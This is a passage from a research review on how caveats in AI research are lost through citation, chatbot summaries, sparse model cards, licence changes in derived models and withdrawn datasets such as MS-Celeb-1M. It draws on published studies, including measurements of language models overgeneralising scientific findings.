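Greenberg also found this distortion in funded grant proposals. He obtained nine that discussed the claim, out of 27 he had requested, and eight contained biased citations or facts that rested on no data. Some applicants used these directly to justify their proposed work. The sample is small, but this is the closest the study comes to showing that a lost qualifier affected what someone did next.

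Greenberg ran no experiments to test the claim, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence "supports" it. He also studied only one belief in one field, but others have since found the pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes a network of 72 studies in which a paper questioning the operation received only two citations.

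Bad news is sometimes cited more than good news, however. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from the chemical, which is used in plastics, were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers reporting none. The harm was those papers' main result, and it gave later authors something to write about. Greenberg suggests that negative findings, by contrast, spread badly because there is little more to say once someone has reported them. Most caveats in AI papers also leave later authors little to add. Later papers are probably much more likely to repeat a warning if its author made the hazard a finding, for instance by measuring how often a face recognition system misidentifies people, than if the author only mentioned it in the last paragraph.

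A researcher could apply Greenberg's method to an AI caveat, such as the NeurIPS paper's warning about genetic risk scores and ancestry. They would collect every paper that cites the work, extract the citing sentence and record whether it mentions ancestry. The number of papers is no longer much of an obstacle, since *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* used a similar method on two networks, the larger of which had 2,926 documents. The method would still miss builders who never publish.

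### When a language model writes the summary

Many readers now learn about papers through chatbots, which could preserve warnings better or worse than human citation does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

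They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers and spoke about a whole category (as in "parental warmth is protective"), moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. One paper reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model summarised it as "an effective and safe treatment option".

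Across all the models, the odds that a summary of an abstract contained a broad conclusion were about twice those for the abstract itself. For ChatGPT-4o they were nine times as high, and for LLaMA 3.3, an open model from Meta, 39 times. Odds ratios sound more dramatic than the percentages behind them, so the percentages are worth seeing. These are for the 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% had a broad conclusion to begin with:

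| Summaries by | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy usually made broad conclusions more likely. Across all the models tested this way, it nearly doubled the odds, though the uncertainty is wide (from 1.1 to 3.3 times). Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy encourages it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. Asking a model to work step by step made no clear difference. Setting the models to their least random mode cut the odds by 76%, but many people use chatbots through an app that doesn't offer this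 setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the Claude models because they found no significant difference between the models' summaries and the originals. This is fair for Claude 2, which nearly matched the abstracts, but too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its share of broad conclusions was double that of the originals, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

They also compared the models with experts who write summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost five times the odds of being broad that the experts' summaries had (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). But the experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a press officer or a busy engineer might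 do no better than the models.

The test is strict enough to count a change from "coffee did not result in" extra heartbeats to "coffee does not increase" them as an overgeneralisation, though few readers would mind it. Scientists write this way too. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as a typical example from research. More importantly for caveats, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the conclusions were, but did not check whether a summary kept the limitations section or a warning about misuse. They also reported no separate results for AI papers.

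### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's design on newer models. Several 2026 studies cover parts of the question and suggest that outright distortion has become rarer in the better models, while omission remains common.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models with experts on 75 questions about papers linking microbes to cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never made up or distorted material, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano did so seven times and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice. All four left out material that the experts had included, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most. The models sometimes noticed important limitations that the experts had missed, but the questions asked them to appraise the evidence. They may not mention limitations to someone who asks only what a paper found.

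*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) reports a more pessimistic result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers. Unsupported claims were the main fault in all three. Linking the models to a database of medical knowledge raised an automatic faithfulness score by 0.013, which is statistically significant but very small in practice.

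Models can also be too cautious. *CalBrief* (2026) tested whether models stated the strength of evidence correctly when they wrote briefings on AI research, and found what it calls a "conservatism failure". Most of this excess caution came from the test's setup, particularly from giving the models more grades of strength to choose between. The study is a pilot with only 16 sets of papers, but it suggests that a heavily hedged summary can still be inaccurate.

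What a model reads may matter as much as how well it summarises. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of a paper. In some fields, mostly outside the social sciences and humanities, the model rated the statement in the abstract as stronger than the one in the discussion. A chatbot that cannot get past a paywall sees only the abstract, so it may repeat the most confident version of the result even if it summarises perfectly. The study used only one model and papers from one publisher. There is also some evidence that confident wording easily misleads models. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* cites a test by Yun and colleagues in which 22 models were more susceptible than people to spin, meaning language that makes a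 trial's results look better than they were.

Machine learning abstracts may also be becoming less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) counted hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" before and after language models came into wide use. Their frequency fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, and by 31.1% at NeurIPS, while the frequency of assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" hardly changed. Authors may be letting chatbots edit out their hedges, but changes in writing style or research topics could also explain the drop. Even the earlier rate amounts to only about one hedge for every three 200-word abstracts, so people who read only the abstract were already getting little warning.

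### Do impact statements affect later citations or use?

No study seems to have linked impact statements to later citations, patents or products. Ashurst and colleagues called the 2020 statements "a unique opportunity" to investigate impact statement requirements. Researchers have paid plenty of attention to how those statements were worded, but the main analyses cover only the text. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it plausible that statements influenced which papers reviewers flagged for ethics review, which would be an effect on the conference rather than on builders.

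Such a study looks feasible. NeurIPS introduced its requirement in a single year, so researchers could compare papers from just before and just after, using papers from conferences without a requirement to account for general trends. Choosing what to count is harder. A good warning might reduce citations by putting builders off, or increase them by attracting people who want to fix the problem, so citation counts would not show whether it had worked. Recording whether later papers mention the hazard, test for it or restrict a use because of it would be better. Since many of the statements were vague, an average over all of them could easily hide any benefit from the few precise ones.

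The closest existing work, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues, traces papers into patents but does not examine warnings. They analysed more than 19,000 computer vision papers and more than 23,000 patents (Scimex, *Big Brother IS watching you!*). In a random subset of 100 papers and 100 patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans (Nature Asia, 2025). In the preprint, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) had counted more than 11,000 surveillance patents that drew on computer vision research. At 74% of the institutions whose papers led to any patents, most of those papers had been used in surveillance patents.

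These figures make it hard to regard surveillance as a rare misuse of computer vision. "What we found instead is pervasive and normalised surveillance," Birhane said in LatestLY's *5 fold surge in research linked to surveillance enabling patents* (2025). The figures also suggest that some papers had no warning for a citation or summary to leave out. 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* reports that papers often refer to people as "objects". Specialists know that "object detection" includes detecting people, but a builder or regulator from another field might read such a paper without realising that the method could be used to watch people.

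A patent is weak evidence of what builders do, though. Companies never build many of the things they patent, and a lawyer may add a citation to a paper that the inventor never read. Some of the patents also cover techniques with several uses. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) uses more careful wording, saying that most of them "can be used in surveillance technologies".

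The published totals don't separate papers with warnings against surveillance from papers without them. Most of the papers were probably too early to have an impact statement, since NeurIPS began to require one only in 2020, the preprint came out in 2023, and patents take time to follow research. The totals therefore can't show whether builders ignored warnings or whether warnings would have helped.

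Researchers could add that comparison by checking each paper for a warning and then looking at its patents. They would have to match papers closely by method and year. Authors are more likely to warn about surveillance when their method is good at following people, and surveillance companies want those methods. Without the matching, papers with warnings could easily have more surveillance patents than papers without, even if every warning had put a few builders off.

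## Whether model cards and datasheets change what readers do

Model cards and datasheets put caveats on the web page where a model or dataset can be downloaded, so builders who never open the paper may still see them. One aim of *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed the datasheet format, was to help people choose data that suits their task. That can only work if authors fill in the parts about limits and builders who read those parts choose differently as a result. Researchers have often counted how many authors fill in these parts, but have rarely tested whether reading them changes what builders choose.

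### What there is to read

The fullest count of model cards is in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which covers Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, and those models received about 90% of all downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, and that share was falling. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section. Since downloads are concentrated on a few models, builders were probably more likely to find a limitations section than the 17.4% figure suggests.

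The top 100 models' cards also contained explicit warnings more often. Of their limitations sections, 89% had a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production, compared with 12% across all cards. Warnings about misuse or unsuitable uses, like the one on CLIP's card, appeared in 45% of the top models' sections on uses and in 8% of such sections overall.

Other counts give very different figures, partly because researchers looked for different things. Liang and colleagues used a program that searched headings and text for keywords. Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, compared 378 cards by hand with the original model card template and found an "Ethical Considerations" section in only one. Many headings had no text under them, including the intended use heading in 31% of the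 cards. Documentation was worse for datasets. Only 28.5% had a card, and in a sample of those cards, only 9% of the sections on considerations for using the data had any content.

Newer studies count risk sections, which overlap with limitations sections but are not identical. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 450,000 model cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks and that 96% of those had copied the text from a set of 2,672 cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which appears to use the same cards, found that about 85% of the cards with risk sections had no substantive information in those sections, and that removing duplicates from the rest left 2,672. Many of the supposed copies were therefore probably blank or nearly blank sections, not warnings copied from another author.

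| Cards from | Researchers | What they looked for | Share of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Oreamuno and colleagues | An ethical considerations section | 0.3% |
| October 2022 | Liang and colleagues | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| July 2024 | Rao and colleagues | Any mention of risks | 14% |
| 2024 | *The AI Model Risk Catalog* | Substantive information about risks | about 2% |

In the catalogue's 2022 snapshot, only 8% of the cards with risk sections lacked risk information. That share later rose to 85%, most likely because more authors started from a template with the headings already in place and never filled them in. If so, a program that only looks for headings would now overcount the warnings.

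Later evidence is less precise but shows little improvement. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that authors often mentioned limitations, bias and safety but rarely described them in depth. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, converted the pages of 97,940 models into machine-readable records and found the limitations fields largely empty. Their program may have missed warnings written in ordinary prose, so this is weaker evidence about what a human reader would find.

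### Better cards for 42 models

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether adding detailed model cards changes downloads. They picked 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, each with no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, taking about 40 minutes per card. The new cards averaged nearly 600 words. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They used 92 similar models, whose cards they left unchanged, as controls.

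They first divided each model's downloads by its own average before the change, so that every model started at about 1 and the biggest ones did not swamp the rest. Then they fitted this formula:

downloads = β₀ + β₁ × (new card) + β₂ × (after) + β₃ × (new card) × (after)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if not. β₀ is the controls' starting level, β₁ is any difference between the two groups at the start, and β₂ is the controls' change over the period. β₃ is the extra change among models that received a card, which is the estimated effect. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's. If downloads rose by 10% for models with new cards and by 4% for the controls, the estimate would be 6 percentage points. The method assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had written cards.

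In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the controls, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest, not very convincingly, that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch because fewer people were at work. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. A general holiday slump should also have lowered the controls' downloads, but those rose slightly. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to be gaining users could explain much of the 29%. The team calls for larger, randomised studies.

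Even if the 29% rise in downloads is accurate, it shows only that people used the models more, not that they used them more carefully. A detailed card normally explains how to get started with a model as well as where it fails, and the instructions alone could attract users. Downloads, like citations, could even fall because a warning worked. A follow-up study could give every model the same instructions but add a precise limitations section to a random half. Researchers could then count how many teams building public software on those models had tested for the failures that the cards named.

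### Popular models have longer cards

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker kind of evidence from a larger sample. The study covered 66,909 Hugging Face models as of February 2026 and recorded 31 features of each, including its size, its file formats and the number of code examples on its card. It compared the top tenth by downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card length was 451 words for the popular models and 234 for the others.

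They also trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones. Given one of each at random, it would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Scrambling the data on card length reduced its accuracy more than scrambling any other feature. The same was true when they measured popularity by users' "likes".

Wu and colleagues state that their results don't establish that writing more attracts users. Popularity could also lead to longer cards, since a company with a well-known model can afford staff to write its card, and users who keep asking the same questions give authors a reason to add answers. The study also excludes most models on the site, because the team dropped every model with fewer than two likes.

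The evidence on caveats has a bigger gap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 31 features distinguishes long cards that explain a model's limits from other long cards. They read 18 popular cards, and a keyword check found material on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. They did not read a matching sample of unpopular cards, so we can't tell whether that share is unusually high. Their advice that authors add a short paragraph on limitations is good, but the study doesn't show whether such a paragraph attracts users or puts them off.

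### Do readers notice the problem?

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020; published as an article in 2021) observed 23 machine learning engineers as they read the materials for an assignment. The client in the assignment, a chain of jewellery shops, wanted software to detect faces in its stores, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. All the engineers received a sample of 171 photographs, of which about 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed men.

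Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to also receive a datasheet, in which Boyd disclosed that the data over-represented white people and men, and that the people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to their publication. The engineers spent about 25 minutes planning what to do while thinking aloud. Boyd then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

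Ten of the 11 participants given a datasheet opened it without encouragement, although people may be more diligent in a study than when working to a deadline. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem before Boyd asked anything, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the datasheet about 15% of the time.

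The engineers' comments as they read are more persuasive. Four of them raised their first ethical concern while looking at the datasheet. Another joked through it ("No, no, really don't care") until reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset's use might affect the people in it, then said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

A datasheet can also reassure people. One engineer took its existence as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". Prunkl and colleagues feared that impact statements could create this same false sense of security. In this case it did little harm, because the engineer then spent longer than anyone else thinking through the ethical problems.

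When Boyd later asked about ethics directly, everyone without a datasheet could name at least one problem. The only person who never named one had received a datasheet and not opened it. So most of the engineers already knew enough to see a problem, but many did not bring it up while they were working. Boyd suggests that just asking engineers about ethics might help a great deal. She recommends asking at irregular intervals, because people who face the question at every meeting may get used to answering "no". The timing of the study may also have helped participants notice problems, since it took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on people's minds.

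### Do they act on it?

An engineer who notices that a dataset contains too few dark-skinned faces may still not know what to do about it. One participant without a datasheet noticed the imbalance and began looking for a way to darken the skin in the existing photographs. Another had the same idea but dropped it after realising that facial features also differ. Several others proposed collecting more varied photographs, which would have been a better remedy.

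The engineers made too few decisions unprompted for Boyd to compare the two groups. During the study, four engineers suggested replacing the dataset altogether, and all four had a datasheet. A datasheet is meant to support that kind of decision, and a split this uneven in favor of the datasheet group would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But the engineers discussed many possible remedies, so chance could easily produce an uneven split on one of them. Six engineers wanted a person to check the system's decisions, and four of those six had no datasheet. One of those four also considered stopping the project.

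Participants made these plans for an imaginary client. In a real job, replacing a dataset might take a team weeks, and the person who proposes it may have to argue with a manager. One participant said it was "important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

Rao and colleagues ran larger trials of reports written by RiskRAG, a program that searches existing model cards and a database of 649 real incidents involving AI. Each report lists a model's possible uses, the risks of each use and ways to reduce them. In the first trial, 50 developers had to argue for adopting a model to help with hiring, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card for this task.

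In the second trial, which was closer to a builder's decision, Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two similar models for media industry tasks. All three groups explained their choices better with the RiskRAG report, and the researchers concluded that the report made people more cautious.

This trial is the best evidence so far that documentation can affect which model someone picks. It also fits the idea that precise caveats do more than vague ones, since the report differed mainly in tying each risk to a particular use and suggesting a remedy. However, the researchers tested their own tool, and they compared a good document with an ordinary one rather than with none. Participants were handed the documents as part of the task and did not have to use the model they chose. Neither Boyd nor Rao and colleagues checked whether participants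 later built anything differently in their own projects.

### Getting authors to write the missing part

If precise warnings can help, authors still have to be persuaded to write them. Hugging Face tried labelling each model's description "Model Card" and publishing guidance on what to include. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) found that this had achieved little. Of the 132 model descriptions it examined from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, 32% stated when not to use the model. Only one of the 50 from Hugging Face discussed ethics or bias. Companies generally did better, as did GitHub developers who had chosen to write a model card.

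Nvidia's model card for PeopleNet shows how useful a limitations section can be. PeopleNet detects people, bags and faces in images. According to the card, the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dim light. A builder could check a shop's cameras against that list in an afternoon.

Bhat and colleagues thought authors would write more if something prompted them while they were still developing the model. They built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write and run code. It works as follows:

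1. A panel beside the code lists the sections of a model card, including ethical considerations.
2. When the author points at a heading, a short description of what belongs there appears, with links to good examples.
3. The author can link a section to the code it describes, which makes it easier to update the card when the code changes.
4. When the author exports the card, DocML lists any sections that are still empty.

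Researchers tested DocML on 16 data scientists, who each spent about 40 minutes choosing and changing models and updating an incomplete model card. Three of the eight who used DocML wrote about ethical considerations, compared with none of the eight who worked without it. Two of those three reported that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs.

But if three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, chance would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using the tool until the end of the second task. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study such nudges, because they had just reminded everyone, including the control group, what a model card should contain. An author who installs DocML for a real project may read the prompts at first but ignore them a month later.

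Some sections of a model card can be fully automated. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental impact sections on Hugging Face came from model-building tools that insert the text automatically. Reporting energy use is easy to automate because a computer can estimate it without the author's input. But to describe a model's limits, someone has to think of ways it might fail and then test them.

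Language models can now draft the rest of a card from a paper and its code, but they may leave out the part that builders need. In *MetaGAI* (2026), a test of such drafts, one model invented almost nothing but omitted about 21% of the information that belonged on the card. Giving it more of the source material barely helped. Other researchers found the same weakness in summaries of papers. It matters more on a card, because a builder can see that an empty limitations section is unfinished but may assume that a hazard missing from a drafted one doesn't exist.

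## What happens to restrictions when work is copied or withdrawn

Builders often download a modified copy, such as a model that somebody has trained further or a dataset that somebody has cropped and relabelled, and may never see the original page or its warnings. A restriction in a licence should be more likely to reach them than a warning in a model card, because many licences require anyone who shares a copy to pass on the terms. Licences are also easier to study. Hugging Face records each model's licence as a machine-readable label, so researchers can compare huge numbers of models with the software that depends on them.

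### Licences that forbid particular uses

Researchers proposed behavioural-use licences for AI in 2018, for teams that wanted to share their work but feared how others might use it. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that not every team can afford a custom legal agreement. Teams that could not afford one often had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it at all. One of the four developers they interviewed said that licensing was "not our expertise".

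The best-known of these licences are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). The version for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, permits people to build on the model but forbids using it to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

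RAIL licences spread from 1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Many of these were image generators, after the popular Stable Diffusion adopted such a licence. In a later count, reported in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models had behavioural-use licences. This share was smaller, but the site had grown so much that it still amounted to almost 80,000 models.

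Owners have few ways to check whether anyone obeys the restrictions. Scanners can find code under a RAIL licence, but McDuff and colleagues doubt that scanners can detect how people use it. Code that counts shoppers may be much the same as code that follows one shopper around the shop. McDuff and colleagues suggest forums for public complaints, and fingerprints or watermarks to help owners recognise a model or its output. Someone would still have to work out whether the use was forbidden, and university groups rarely have anyone to do that. When McDuff and colleagues wrote, no court had tested the clauses.

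Owners sometimes loosen the licence terms on their own work. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and later switched back. The Chinese company DeepSeek put behavioural clauses on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. The owners of Dolma, a training dataset, also dropped their behavioural clauses, so models trained on it could be released under Apache-2.0. Owners have the right to do this. People who copy or build on a restricted model usually don't, but many put a looser licence on the result anyway.

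### From model to application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from datasets to models, and from models into applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A file can name a model without using it, for instance in a comment, so they checked for real use in several steps:

1. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for files in the programming language Python that contained a model's full name.
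2. They converted each file into a syntax tree, a map of the code's structure that leaves out comments.
3. They searched the tree for any of about 11,000 patterns of code that run a model. This left 136,375 repositories, or project folders, which used 6,999 of the models.
4. They ran a licence scanner on each repository's licence and notice files and compared the results with the model's licence.

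Licences could be compared on 362,424 links between a model and an application. The two licences conflicted on 128,568 of these links (35.5%), nearly always because the application's licence was permissive and the model's was stricter. Applications kept non-commercial terms in 6.7% of cases. They kept licences written specially for machine learning, the group that includes behavioural-use licences, in only 0.4%.

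The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues wrote their own compatibility rules and also applied two existing sets to the same links:

| Step | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | European Commission's rules | Rules from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

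The older rules were designed for ordinary software and largely omit machine learning licences. Jewitt and colleagues found that these licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if the programmer's own code has a different licence. They therefore counted a conflict wherever a permissive licence had replaced a machine learning one. These cases make up 85% of all their conflicts at this step, and without them the conflict rate would be about 5%. Their rules seem better for studying caveats, since the older ones leave out the clauses that forbid harmful uses.

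But changing the licence does not prove that anyone used the model in a forbidden way. Suppose a programmer uses a restricted language model to suggest recipes and puts the MIT licence on the code. The programmer may have broken the duty to pass on the terms, but nobody has used the model for anything its owner objects to. Another programmer could copy the terms faithfully and then break them in a private product that licence scanners cannot reach. Jewitt and colleagues also built a program that recommends compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts, so programmers could resolve most of them by choosing a different licence, without changing what the software does.

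It is also unclear how many of these programmers were required to pass anything on. Their code often only names the model, and the user's computer then downloads it from Hugging Face, where the original licence still appears. Whether the requirement covers such code depends on the wording of each licence.

The harm is more likely to come when someone next copies the work. A builder who finds the recipe program sees an MIT licence and has no particular reason to look up the model's own terms. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that programmers treat models like software libraries and choose permissive licences out of convenience or habit. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess because they didn't ask any programmers.

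A smaller survey, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023), found similar conflicts between projects' licences and the terms of the data they use. It covered 70 popular computer vision projects on GitHub that stated their licence and the data they used. All 70 licences allowed commercial use, but 31 projects used data whose terms did not. Another 10 used data with compatible terms, and 29 used data whose terms remained unclear even after the researchers emailed dataset creators.

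### Even a copyright notice gets lost

Following behavioural clauses takes a builder a lot of effort, but keeping a permissive licence's text and copyright notice with the work, as the licence requires, takes almost none. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people do so.

People who reused a model often had no licence text or copyright notice to include. Of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, only 132 (3.2%) came with both the full licence text and a copyright notice. One small language model without the full text is used in 907 applications. Large organisations did no better, as only 7 of the 462 models and datasets from 15 leading publishers had both. Among the applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both, which suggests that programmers know how to include them. GitHub projects usually have a separate licence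 file, whereas publishers on Hugging Face tend to only pick a licence label for the model card.

For the few models that had both documents, Jewitt and colleagues then checked whether the applications using each model included its notice. They found the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). Dataset notices appeared in models somewhat more often, in 16 of 58 cases. The program ignored punctuation and capitalization but otherwise needed an exact match, so it would have missed reworded notices.

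These notices identify the work's owner. They contain no warning, and losing one harms nobody except perhaps the owner. But if builders rarely carry over one line that the licence requires, they seem unlikely to carry over a paragraph of caveats that they are free to drop. The figure may again be low partly because some code names a model without including a copy of it. If so, many of the programmers did nothing wrong, but the next reader of their code still would not see the notice.

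### Down the family tree

Other developers may modify a model several times before it reaches an application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A "parent" is the model a developer started from, and a "child" is the result of further training or another change, such as compressing the model to run on a cheaper computer. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations when the trees were mapped.

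Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 15% of the pairs had different licences. They counted how often each of the 20 most common licences replaced each of the others, then ranked the licences so that as many changes as possible went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. The ranking fitted 84% of the changes, compared with about half if developers had changed licences at random. It runs broadly from restrictive licences to looser ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models came first, followed by two for Meta's Llama models and two from the RAIL family. MIT was ninth and Apache-2.0 thirteenth.

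Gemma's licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. Models derived from Gemma models that had a different licence most often used Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which prohibits sexual chatbots. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) classifies a similar change, from a RAIL licence to any other kind, as a licence conflict because the required restrictions are lost.

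The licence stayed the same in 85% of parent-child pairs, compared with 0.4% for applications. But more than 60% of the licences that models declare are permissive, and a permissive licence has little left to loosen. Laufer and colleagues do not report how often children keep a restrictive licence, which is the figure that matters most for caveats. They suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of lawsuits. Developers may also not read the parent's licence, and a count of labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

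A parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of the children's cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues measured length but did not check which parts were missing. A child's card could drop tables of test scores and link to the parent's card without losing any warnings. Few cards describe limitations, so most children probably had no such section to inherit. Someone could test whether warnings are lost by taking the parents that do have a limitations section and looking for its main points in the children's cards.

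### When the owner withdraws a dataset

Owners can take down a dataset if they decide it does too much harm, as the owners of two well-known datasets did in April 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million photographs of people described as celebrities, many of whom were fairly ordinary people who had not consented. DukeMTMC held footage from cameras on Duke University's campus, for testing software that tracks people from one camera to the next. Researchers and journalists had reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets.

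In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) collected papers that cited either dataset, an older one called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or well-known derivatives of the three. They sampled 946 of these papers, and one author read each to see which data it had used.

Sampled papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The sample covered a fifth of the papers on these two datasets, so the full totals would be roughly 270 and 365. Some of the research must have begun before the withdrawal, and some papers may already have been under review by then. Peng and colleagues also missed papers that used derivatives they didn't know about, so the true totals could be higher.

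Most of this use involved derived datasets or trained models rather than the files that the owners had taken down. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 of the 54 uses were of the original dataset, 17 were of derived datasets and 26 were of models already trained on the photographs. For DukeMTMC, 72 of the 73 uses were of derived datasets, mainly a cropped version for recognising the same person in different pictures. Taking down the originals did not remove these datasets and models, and copies of MS-Celeb-1M itself remained available on file-sharing sites.

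The owners had not told people to stop either. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which made the removal sound routine. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules, but a researcher looking for the dataset would have found only a dead link. The 80 Million Tiny Images creators did post a notice on the dataset's website asking people to stop using the pictures and delete their copies. Even so, the NeurIPS team mentioned earlier used the dataset in 2021 because a previous paper had, and a notice on a website doesn't reach people who never visit it.

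Some researchers knew a dataset had been withdrawn and had a reason to use it anyway. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) examines whether a face recognition system identifies people differently if their photographs were in its training data. The researchers needed a realistic dataset, and they openly chose a version of MS-Celeb-1M that a group at Imperial College London still offered. Counting this as a failure of the withdrawal would be harsh.

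*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a large collection of images and captions, goes further and rejects withdrawal as a remedy, arguing that closing a dataset after an audit does little about the underlying problems and makes the data harder for researchers to examine. This is a good reason to keep a copy that auditors can consult, perhaps through gated access. It does less to justify leaving the dataset open to everyone, since most people who download face photographs aren't auditing them.

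### Terms that disappear with the page

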